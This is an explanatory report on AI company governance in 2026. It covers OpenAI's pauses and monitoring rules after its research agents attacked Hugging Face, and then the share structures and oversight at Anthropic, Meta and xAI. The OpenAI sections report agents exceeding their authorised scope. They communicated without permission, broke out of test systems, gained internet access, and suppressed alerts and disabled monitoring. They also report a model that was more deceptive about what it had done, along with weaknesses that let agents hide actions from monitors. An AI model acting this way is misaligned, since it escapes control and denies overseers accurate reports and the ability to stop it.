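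AI companies have often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". A strict reading of that promise would cover what the team saw in May, because nobody knew then how significant it was. By 23 October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. This does not conflict with California's figure of more than 80 losses of control, which counts incidents during testing.

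### From the August pause to a shelved model

OpenAI's staff stopped the evaluation on 20 July, and on 25 July the company ended all training and use of the research model mainly responsible for the attack. Over the next two months it made several larger decisions to stop or resume work. It has explained most of them publicly without saying who made them.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, its next major model, and that it would slow the model's development. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

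Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a wider pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The public heard about this pause after it had ended, but the largest planned training run was still on hold.

The post does not name the person who ordered the pause or any board body that approved it. Sam Altman defended the policy to *TIME*, saying that safety was "more important than any company's momentum", as quoted by Forkast. As chief executive he would normally have the authority to order a pause, but his public defence of the decision does not prove that he made it.

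The same post describes a new rule for stopping work. Monitoring software examines agents' actions and reasoning, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, the software pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

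The rule reverses the default that applied in June, when the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the test and did not think they had one. Under the new rule, they would have needed proof that the alert was false to keep it running. They could not have given that proof, because the agents were communicating without permission. The decision to stop took more than three weeks, but would have taken about an hour under the rule. OpenAI has not said whether the board approved the rule. It estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, a cost that managers under pressure might later want to cut.

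OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. On 1 September, it classified GPT-6 Astra as critical and said it believed the safeguards were sufficient for release (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it would slow down, and described it as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI had some evidence that the delay had been useful. It built a simulated test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack, and placed targets in the surrounding systems to see whether models would go after them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that took a smaller part in the attack, did so in 56% of the tests when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards. Astra never went after the targets, but OpenAI designed and graded the test itself, and a simulation includes only the targets its designers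 thought of.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) may have reviewed the release. OpenAI did not mention a review when it announced that Astra was safe enough, though that was the obvious time to mention one.

The next pause came within three weeks, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which is probably wrong. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI said it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which means the pause began on 20 September.

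On 28 September, during that pause and a day before its annual developers' conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained that the model was less "lazy" than its predecessor but fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done. ITPro cites reports that the model was more deceptive than earlier versions. It is unclear whether Jain made the decision, and OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally. The improvement that the company had reported for Astra evidently did not carry over to the next version.

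OpenAI announced the October restart 22 days after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they succeeded by finding previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed those flaws and barred frontier models in training from the internet. It said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors.

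Other findings from October cast doubt on the monitors. METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI models, reported on 22 October that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The one-hour rule also gives little protection against an agent that can stop the alert, and OpenAI had reported earlier in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

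SecurityBrief reported that by late July OpenAI said it was regularly briefing the SSC on the new controls and how they affected research. OpenAI's announcements do not show the committee ordering a pause, refusing a restart or approving Astra. Managers may have acted before the committee needed to, or its questions may have influenced them in private, but outsiders cannot check either possibility.

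Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that when a company is asked who can say no, it should name a person, give a date and a number, and point to a stop that it has used or tested. OpenAI can meet most of that standard. It has stopped work and published the dates and lengths of its pauses, but it has not named the person who made each decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also extend the record to earlier choices, such as which incidents a company classes as minor, because a release follows from many smaller decisions. The advice of 27 June was one of those decisions.

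### Official investigations

State officials began asking questions while OpenAI was still investigating. In the last week of August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. Iowa's attorney general leads a group of 15 states seeking answers about the attack, according to Adevărul's *Procurorul General al Californiei deschide o nouă anchetă*, a Romanian report that draws on Reuters.

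The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, is conducting a broader inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Reuters, as cited by Adevărul, calls it the first formal US enforcement investigation focused on the dangers of AI agents acting on their own. On 14 October the commission served OpenAI and Anthropic with demands for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

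California has gone furthest. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September, arguing that developers are responsible for preventing cyberattacks by their models during testing as well as after release (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). In November he filed the first lawsuit by a state over the attacks. He wants the court to penalize OpenAI, order it to change its practices and make it give up any profits from the conduct he calls risky.

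His complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI's admission that it missed early signals supports part of this, since staff saw the agents' behaviour and testing continued. The admission does not show that anyone senior understood the danger and accepted it. Internal messages and committee papers could show whether anyone did. A court or the FTC can compel OpenAI to produce them, a power that OpenAI's own investigators and invited reviewers lacked.

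California has a financial interest in the AI industry. AI companies in the state attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). About half was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but an order that stopped OpenAI's work for a long time would cost California tax revenue.

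### The claim that no company can slow down alone

OpenAI made its decisions while it and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out in August that their differing responses could put them on different timetables for new models. Anthropic had just said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

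The companies also have large computing bills. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate from the news site The Information that Anthropic's agreements for computing power could be worth up to $517 billion. Much of that covers future years. A delayed model brings in no revenue, but the company must still pay for the computing power it has committed to use, so each week of delay costs more than the lost sales.

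In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the industry must improve its most advanced models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Altman agreed and made the same commitment for OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported the direction but said the details needed work. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and cited Meta's delay of a model over safety and security concerns.

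As Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise the problem the leaders described, a company can slow its own work but not its competitors'. If it pauses alone, it may lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Amodei also argued that democratic countries can slow down only so far, because they see a need to stay ahead of China, and he thought the more ambitious global agreements were unlikely.

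Competition could give a company's directors a financial reason to refuse a pause that would benefit society. Suppose a three-month pause would cut the company's risk of a serious accident by one percentage point, and that an accident would cost the company $100 billion and outsiders $500 billion. On average, the pause saves the company $1 billion and outsiders $5 billion. But if customers worth $4 billion move to competitors during the pause, the company ends up $3 billion worse off. If every company pauses, none loses customers to a competitor that kept working, and each gains $1 billion on average.

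A shorter pause can save a company more than it costs. If a two-week pause removed half of the same risk and cost only $200 million in lost business, the company would gain $300 million even if it paused alone.

OpenAI's record fits this pattern. It stopped some training for two weeks in the summer and again for 11 days in September, and resumed after fixing specific faults. Both pauses were less than a third of the roughly seven weeks that a leading model typically stays first on Epoch AI's index. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also set OpenAI back less than it might have, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and OpenAI had added two more models the week before and promised others soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Anthropic likewise withheld Claude Mythos from the public but let approved organisations use it. None of these decisions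 required a company to fall far behind its competitors.

These delays disprove the strongest version of the claim, that competition makes any pause impossible. OpenAI slowed down in August while Anthropic was saying it had no need to. This gives Zuckerberg's position some support, since companies delayed risky work without waiting for an agreement. But a company that delays a model decides how long to wait, and it can resume work when the delay becomes uncomfortable.

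OpenAI's own test caused the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI could prevent a repeat by pausing and repairing its test systems, whatever its competitors did. Pausing would do much less against a danger that comes from the whole industry's progress, such as widely available models that can break into most computer networks. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to soon be about as capable as its own. A model from the Chinese developer Moonshot has already escaped a test environment, according to Engadget's *OpenAI slows down Astra development due to cybersecurity concerns*.

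A shared legal requirement would reduce the disadvantage of adopting safeguards before competitors do. In August OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, which would make its competitors pay for safeguards it was already installing. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told *Fortune* that such rules might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which are less able to afford the staff and technology. OpenAI had made a similar argument about smaller companies' costs a year earlier, when it was lobbying for fewer state requirements.

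Competition is a weaker excuse for keeping secret who makes decisions. A company could publish the name of the person who can stop a training run, and say when the board must hear about an incident, without revealing anything useful about its models or delaying them. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest starting with these disclosures because one company can make them without waiting for the others.

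## Anthropic's trust, its founders' votes and its stock-market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. They give buyers a claim on the company's profits but almost no say in who runs it. Anthropic sold the shares at $83 each, above the range it had first set. Together with private sales to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, the offering raised more than $107 billion and valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

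The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic's seven co-founders control most of the votes on nearly everything else that shareholders decide.

### Five classes of shares

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that Anthropic's founders wanted a legal structure that would commit the company to safety while letting it earn profits for investors. They registered the company as a public benefit corporation and added the trust in 2023. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company created a new class of stock, Class T, for the trust alone to hold.

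The founders' special share came with the listing. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic was seeking this control and also planned a class of employee stock to break ties on some corporate issues. The prospectus, which describes the company to investors before it sells them shares, sets out five classes of stock.

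| Class | Who holds it | Share in profits | What its holders vote on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | Yes | General matters, at one vote per share, up to 49.9% of the total |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | A few specified matters |
| F | A company that the seven founders own (one share) | No | General matters, with 50.1% of the total |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | Nothing, except where the law requires it |
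| T | The trust (one share) | No | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |

Four of the seven founders, a majority, can decide how to cast the Class F vote. If there is no majority, the Class F votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. For example, if Class A holders favoured a proposal by 70 to 30, the Class F votes would also split 70 to 30 and the proposal would pass.

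The founders could give away most of their shares and keep their voting power. Together they own about 10% of Anthropic, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). They have pledged 80% of it to charity. If they gave that much away and nothing else changed, they would own 2% of the company and still cast 50.1% of the votes. Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away up to 98% of their shares without losing a say over the Class F vote. Founders can lose their place in the group if they leave the company, die or sell too many shares, or if the others remove them for cause. The Class F share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

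Google and Amazon, two of Anthropic's largest suppliers, hold non-voting shares. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund also holds 846.8 million non-voting shares, roughly 5% of the company, according to Lichtenberg. The fund's stake was worth about $70 billion at the offer price, but it gives whoever runs the fund no influence over the board.

Founder control is common in technology. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The trust above Anthropic's founders is unusual. Anthropic says in its prospectus that the whole arrangement has no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

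The arrangement prevents the "amoral drift" through takeover that Hart and Zingales described. A bidder who bought every Class A share would hold 49.9% of the general vote and could not elect any director against the founders' wishes.

### If every Class A shareholder voted against the board

Suppose Anthropic's models cause a serious accident, and all Class A shareholders, including the founders, vote those shares to replace all seven directors.

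Class A shareholders have no vote on four of the seats, because only the trust can elect or remove those directors. The other three belong to Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, who is president and chairs the board; and a director whom Anthropic had not yet named when it drafted the prospectus, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Class A shareholders can vote on those three, but they cast 49.9% of the votes. Even if they all voted against a director, the founders could use their Class F share to keep that director by 0.2 percentage points. In practice the margin would be wider, because the founders would vote their Class A shares the same way.

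If the founders deadlocked, their share of the vote would follow the Class A vote and the shareholders would win all three seats. The trust's four directors would still outvote the three new ones.

Shareholders would gain more influence over the board once the Class F share lapsed, but only slowly. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. If one of the shareholders' three seats came up for election each year, they would need three annual meetings to replace all three directors, and the trust would still choose the majority. Companies once used such staggered boards to fend off hostile takeovers, and Anthropic has long worried about AI falling into the wrong hands. But most large American companies now elect every director annually so that shareholders can respond faster.

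### If shareholders sued over the public benefit

Anthropic's charter commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". Willison (2026) found this wording in every version after 2021 and up to 2024. The listing made it far cheaper for shareholders to sue the directors over that commitment.

Delaware's statute requires shareholders who sue to own together at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, $2 million of its stock, whichever is less. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% of Anthropic would be worth $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies. Shareholders would need 24,097 shares to meet it at the offer price of $83, or 20,583 at the first day's closing price of $97.17. A hundred people who had each bought about $20,000 of stock could bring the case, whereas before the listing only the largest investors could have met the 2%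 requirement.

Suppose shareholders sue the directors after the board approves a model that later helps criminals break into hospitals. They argue that the directors gave too little weight to the people the release might harm. The directors produce minutes showing that they read the test results, discussed the hospitals' exposure and decided that the benefits were greater. The directors will probably win unless the shareholders can show a conflict of interest, or that nobody of sound judgment would have approved the release. The shareholders' chances would be much better if the minutes showed that the board had never discussed the danger.

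Investors who want the opposite could also sue with the same $2 million stake. A hedge fund could argue that the directors had delayed a model for two months without properly considering the lost sales. The statute protects the directors equally well in that case, so cheaper lawsuits will probably lead Anthropic's board to keep fuller records of why it releases or delays a model. Even a successful suit would leave the same directors in office, unless the trust or the founders chose to remove them.

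### Who can end the trust

When Anthropic created the trust, it included provisions it called "failsafe", which let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company did not say how large a supermajority was needed, so in June 2024 a researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, obtained its charter from the State of Delaware. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he wrote that the voting thresholds were the only new information of moderate importance in the charter, and that his concerns about the trust still stood.

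According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, one route until November 2025 required 75% of the voting power, excluding the trust's own stock and non-voting preferred shares. A second route required majorities of the founders and of the preferred stock. The entry relies on an automated check of the documents, so the details may be wrong.

Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch" because it would let the investors end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. They think it makes a breakdown like those at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI much less likely at Anthropic, because trustees who know investors can dismiss them should hesitate to start a fight over a minor cause.

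The trust can still be overridden after the listing, but outside investors no longer seem able to do this by themselves. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker also reports that changing the structure requires substantial agreement from several parties. If shares carry the same votes on ending the trust as they do in a general vote, Class A holders have at most 49.9% and cannot reach a majority without the founders, let alone a supermajority.

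The change weakens Fried and Reiter's case for Anthropic's design. They found it reassuring that trustees who did too much would answer to people with money at risk. The founders have plenty of money at risk, but they run the company that the trust is supposed to check, and they may judge "too much" differently from an outside investor. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the interests of the trust and the founders may not match those of other shareholders.

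Employees hold the other part of the override through their Class E shares. According to thezvi, they get these votes almost entirely in proportion to the Anthropic stock they have pledged to charity. If two engineers each own 10,000 shares, and one has pledged 8,000 and the other none, the first holds nearly all of the pair's Class E votes. This rule addresses one worry in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, that staff with equity will press for profit. The first engineer keeps only a fifth of any rise in the share price, although she may still want her charity to receive as much as possible.

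In 2023, OpenAI's employees had no vote on who ran the company, and got their chief executive back by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees and founders have a legal procedure for overruling the trust. A dispute at Anthropic might therefore do less damage to the business, but the trustees would find it even harder than OpenAI's board did to win against a popular chief executive.

The balance of power will shift toward the trust over time, because the employees' shares expire along with the founders' Class F share and the trust's share does not expire. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but not until well after the company thinks AI will have transformed the world. If he is right, the trust will have the least power while AI is transforming the world, which is when its judgment matters most.

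Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share changing hands or ceasing to exist. If someone with no commitment to the mission acquired it, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, according to the Reuters report on KSL. But the new holder could pick directors who interpret that purpose loosely.

### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, and the trustees have since elected their own successors. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

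Turnover among the trustees has been high. By mid-2024 two of the original five had left and the trust had not replaced them. One was Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. In January 2026 the trust appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice (Anthropic, 2026). By late October he was not among the four serving trustees Lichtenberg listed, and a fifth seat was empty.

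The four were Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national-security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Bernanke had joined in June and Stubbs in October, so two of the four had served less than six months when Anthropic listed.

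Anthropic intends the trust to include expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Stubbs can probably follow a technical argument about a model, but none of the four trustees is known mainly for research on AI safety. thezvi describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. This matters less for choosing directors, which requires a sense of who will ask hard questions, than it would if the trustees had to judge test results themselves.

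These trustees have no stake in Anthropic and do not sit on its board, so unlike most of OpenAI's Foundation directors, they don't have to judge their own decisions.

### From the trust to a release

The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive or stop a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They influence the company through advice and their choice of directors. NDTV Profit also found that the prospectus describes no direct power over Dario Amodei's job as chief executive.

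If the trustees wanted to stop a dangerous release against the wishes of Anthropic's managers, they would have to work through the board:

1. The trustees learn of the danger. They reportedly receive regular safety briefings, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers.
2. They ask the directors they elected to hold the release.
3. If those directors refuse, the trustees remove them and elect others.
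4. The new directors, with four votes out of seven, order the managers to wait, and replace the chief executive if he will not.

The last two steps could take weeks, because the trustees would have to find people willing to join a board during a dispute. Managers could release the model in the meantime. The trust might also be one vote short. According to thezvi, the rules for one of its four seats are more complicated than those for the others. If the trust lost that seat, its directors would be a minority.

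Replacing Dario Amodei as chief executive would not end his influence. He holds one of the three seats that the trust does not fill, and if he stayed in the founders' group he could still vote with the others on the Class F share. He, his co-founders and the employees could then try to overrule the trust. OpenAI's directors were defeated in 2023 because they lacked staff support, and Anthropic's structure would not automatically give the trustees that support.

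It is also unclear who at Anthropic has the final word on a release in ordinary times. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board. OpenAI's agreement with California, by contrast, names a committee that can halt a release. The trust's power to choose Anthropic's directors is broader than that committee's power to halt a release, but much harder to use in the few days before a launch.

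Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Its two members at the time of the filing were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Narasimhan is used to deciding whether a product is safe enough to sell, but in an industry where a regulator reviews the evidence first. Neither man has a background in AI research, unlike Kolter and Christiano on OpenAI's larger committee, so Anthropic's committee depends on the company's staff, or on advisers it hires, to explain what a test result means.

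Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company and exempts it from some governance rules. The committee that nominates directors and oversees governance would normally consist of independent directors, but Anthropic is using the exemption to include Daniela Amodei. Between them, she and her brother hold the posts of chief executive, president and chair of the board.

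That gives her no power over the trust's seats, because the trustees can elect whom they like, but busy trustees may rely on the committee's suggestions. Financial Express reports that a majority of the board's directors are independent, as are all members of the audit and compensation committees. Anthropic has therefore used the exemption sparingly so far, but has applied it to the committee where a founder's influence matters most for future oversight.

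### What Anthropic tells investors about lost profit

In the prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". It adds that pursuing its public benefit could mean delaying or abandoning opportunities. These warnings make it harder for a shareholder to claim later that the company concealed its priorities, and they allow but do not require the directors to give up profit.

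Anthropic says it showed restraint by limiting access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity abilities, and by forgoing image and video generators to keep computing power for research and safety. Mythos is the better evidence, since Anthropic had a finished product that many customers would have paid for. The company may have given up little by skipping image generation, because doing so let it concentrate on programming tools, which became its most successful business.

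thezvi thinks that the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay real costs for safety, because the company wanted to sound as normal as possible to investors. That may only reflect the habits of securities lawyers. But people who bought shares on the strength of a reassuring document will be more surprised, and probably angrier, when the company does delay an important model.

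Anthropic's computing contracts could make a long pause expensive. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes, the company must pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it cannot cancel most of the agreements. It owes $111 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon's cloud business, whether or not it uses the computers. Spread evenly, the $450 billion is between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion at an annual rate. If a pause cut sales sharply, most of the remaining revenue would go to suppliers.

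The company could nonetheless afford a short pause. At the end of June it had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover at least two years of those average payments before it raised more from the listing. The financial pressure on the directors comes mainly from their fear of losing customers to competitors.

### The pledge to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards for a model. Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In place of the old thresholds, the company relies more on roadmaps of planned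 safety work and published risk reports.

The argument for the change is that a company achieves little by slowing down alone. Anthropic has since taken the same position. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators (the outside assessors it promised in September) even if its competitors don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also reports that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research.

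Transformer titled its article on the rewrite *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The new condition does remove most of the pledge's force. By Epoch AI's count, a lead typically lasts only about seven weeks, so a company that will pause only when it is comfortably ahead may seldom meet that condition. The company's own managers also judge how big its lead is.

An unconditional rule has a practical advantage over a conditional one because staff know to stop when a test crosses a line, without anyone first having to weigh the state of the market. Without such a rule, a pause depends on people making a difficult judgment at the time, which puts more of the burden on the directors and trustees. Anthropic's defenders could reply, with some justification, that the old pledge was never tested and might have collapsed under pressure, in which case the new policy is at least more honest.

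Before the rewrite, the policy required the board to approve any changes in consultation with the trust. Directors could therefore have refused the new version, while the trustees could give advice and replace the directors they had elected. The new version took effect, so the trust did not use that power to prevent it. The trustees may have agreed with the managers' reasoning, or they may have objected but decided that the issue did not justify a confrontation. The public would know which if the trustees' advice had been published.

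Some of the people now responsible for Anthropic's safety had no part in the decision to rewrite the policy. The trust appointed Narasimhan to the board on 14 April, seven weeks after the rewrite took effect, and Bernanke and Stubbs became trustees later. They could press the company to restore the pledge, because the policy is not part of the charter and the board can change it again.

Anthropic dropped its pledge nine months before the public could buy its shares, so demands from stock-market investors cannot explain the decision. Its share classes protect the directors from shareholders who want faster growth, but not from the pressure of a competitor that is only weeks behind.

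## Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind: AI companies without a mission guardian

Meta, Google and SpaceX also build frontier models, but no trust or foundation oversees their boards. Google owns Google DeepMind, and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, owns xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Musk runs SpaceX and Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, and each holds most of his company's votes. Google's two founders together hold just over half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, but neither is its chief executive.

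### Who can overrule Zuckerberg

Zuckerberg has about 14% of the economic interest in Meta and 61% of the votes, according to the shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. The gap exists because he owns nearly all of Meta's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while Class A shares carry one. Class B made up 16% of the shares and 66% of the votes present at Meta's annual meeting on 27 May, based on the company's share counts (Meta, 2026).

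Like Anthropic, Meta is a controlled company, so Nasdaq does not require most of its directors to be independent. Eleven of the 12 are independent anyway, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document it sends shareholders before they vote. The independent directors meet without Zuckerberg, who chairs the board. Their leader, Robert Kimmitt, can call special meetings and add items to the agenda.

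Meta's executives serve at the board's discretion, so the other directors could dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive if he insisted on releasing a dangerous model. But every director stands for election each year, so by the next annual meeting he could vote out everyone who had opposed him. If Class B shares ever lost their voting majority, Meta would switch to a staggered board, as Anthropic would once its founders' special share lapsed.

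Zuckerberg also influences the choice of directors. The committee that nominates them is independent under Nasdaq's rules, but its chair, Peggy Alford, was chief financial officer of his philanthropic organisation from 2017 to 2019. Corpgov's *Meta AGM Results* estimates that she won only 56.3% of the votes cast in May by shareholders other than Zuckerberg.

Meta gives oversight of generative AI to its audit and privacy committee, whose three members also oversee the accounts, tax, cybersecurity, privacy and young users' well-being. The committee started work in June 2025 and met five times that year. A separate risk and strategy committee, which covers technology and product development, met twice. Neither committee's published list of duties includes approving or halting a model's release, a power that OpenAI's safety committee has in writing. Meta's February 2025 safety framework, the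 Frontier AI Framework, left release approvals to a leadership team inside the company.

Meta's founder controls the votes, but a regulator has imposed a check on the company in one area, privacy. Under an FTC order, an outside assessor reviews Meta's privacy programme every two years, and members of the audit and privacy committee must meet special independence and compliance requirements. The proxy statement describes no equivalent for dangerous AI capabilities.

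### Shareholder proposals and the children's safety settlement

The board opposed all ten shareholder proposals at the May meeting, five of which are shown in the table. The last column excludes Zuckerberg's 3.42 billion votes, assuming that he voted against each proposal and that the holders of all other shares present voted. If some did not, support among the other shareholders was higher.

| Proposal | Support from all votes | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
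|---|---|---|
| Report on oversight of the data used for AI | 10.2% | about 30% |
| Data-protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | about 19% |
| Report on tying executives' pay to children's safety | 3.4% | about 10% |
| Change the dual-class share structure | 26.5% | about 78% |
| Publish voting results by share class | 20.1% | about 59% |

Zuckerberg's votes decided the two proposals about voting rights. This is consistent with PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, which estimates that most independent shareholders supported similar proposals in earlier years. The proposals on AI and children's safety would have failed even without his votes. Taking away a founder's extra votes would make him answer to investors, but Meta's investors showed little interest in forcing the company to be more careful.

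An investor may also vote against a proposal because they dislike its terms or its sponsor. The National Legal and Policy Center, which asked for the report on AI data, cited Meta's past privacy fines and the risk of using personal or copyrighted material. According to Boardroom Alpha, Meta's managers replied that the company already reviewed those risks and that another report would duplicate that work. Some shareholders may have agreed with them.

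The vote on children's safety looks worse in hindsight. ICCR (2026), an investor coalition that supported the proposal, had warned of growing legal costs and pointed to a $375 million jury verdict in New Mexico in March. The Straits Times reported that Meta, after years of resisting shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety, agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to resolve them. The maximum equals about 11 weeks of Meta's operating profit at its 2025 rate.

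ICCR also claims that Meta's executives had known of the harm to young people for nearly a decade. ICCR was campaigning for votes, so the claim needs independent support. If the claim is true, the threat of lawsuits did not make Meta act in time, even though the eventual bill was enormous.

### The delay of Muse

Zuckerberg announced on 15 September 2026 that Meta had held back Muse for several months to work on safety and security. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) describes Muse as a personal AI agent, while ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes it as an advanced model.

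He did not say who decided on the delay, only that "we" had done it as part of Meta's daily work, without first asking competitors to do the same. As chief executive, he could have ordered the delay or accepted a recommendation from his staff. He did not mention the board, the dates, or what the company found and fixed.

The delay shows that a company without a mission guardian can postpone a product when its leader agrees. A harder test would be a case where safety staff wanted to wait and Zuckerberg did not, but no such case is public.

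### xAI, from public benefit to SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. In 2025, Fan and Nguyen grouped it with OpenAI and Anthropic as a company whose structure reflected concern about AI safety. But CNBC reported in August 2025, citing Nevada state records, that xAI had ended its benefit corporation status by May 2024, the year Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. xAI had not publicly announced the change.

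Being a benefit corporation never gave xAI a mission guardian, because Musk controlled the company throughout. However, when xAI gave up that status, its directors lost one legal reason they could have cited for refusing a profitable but risky product.

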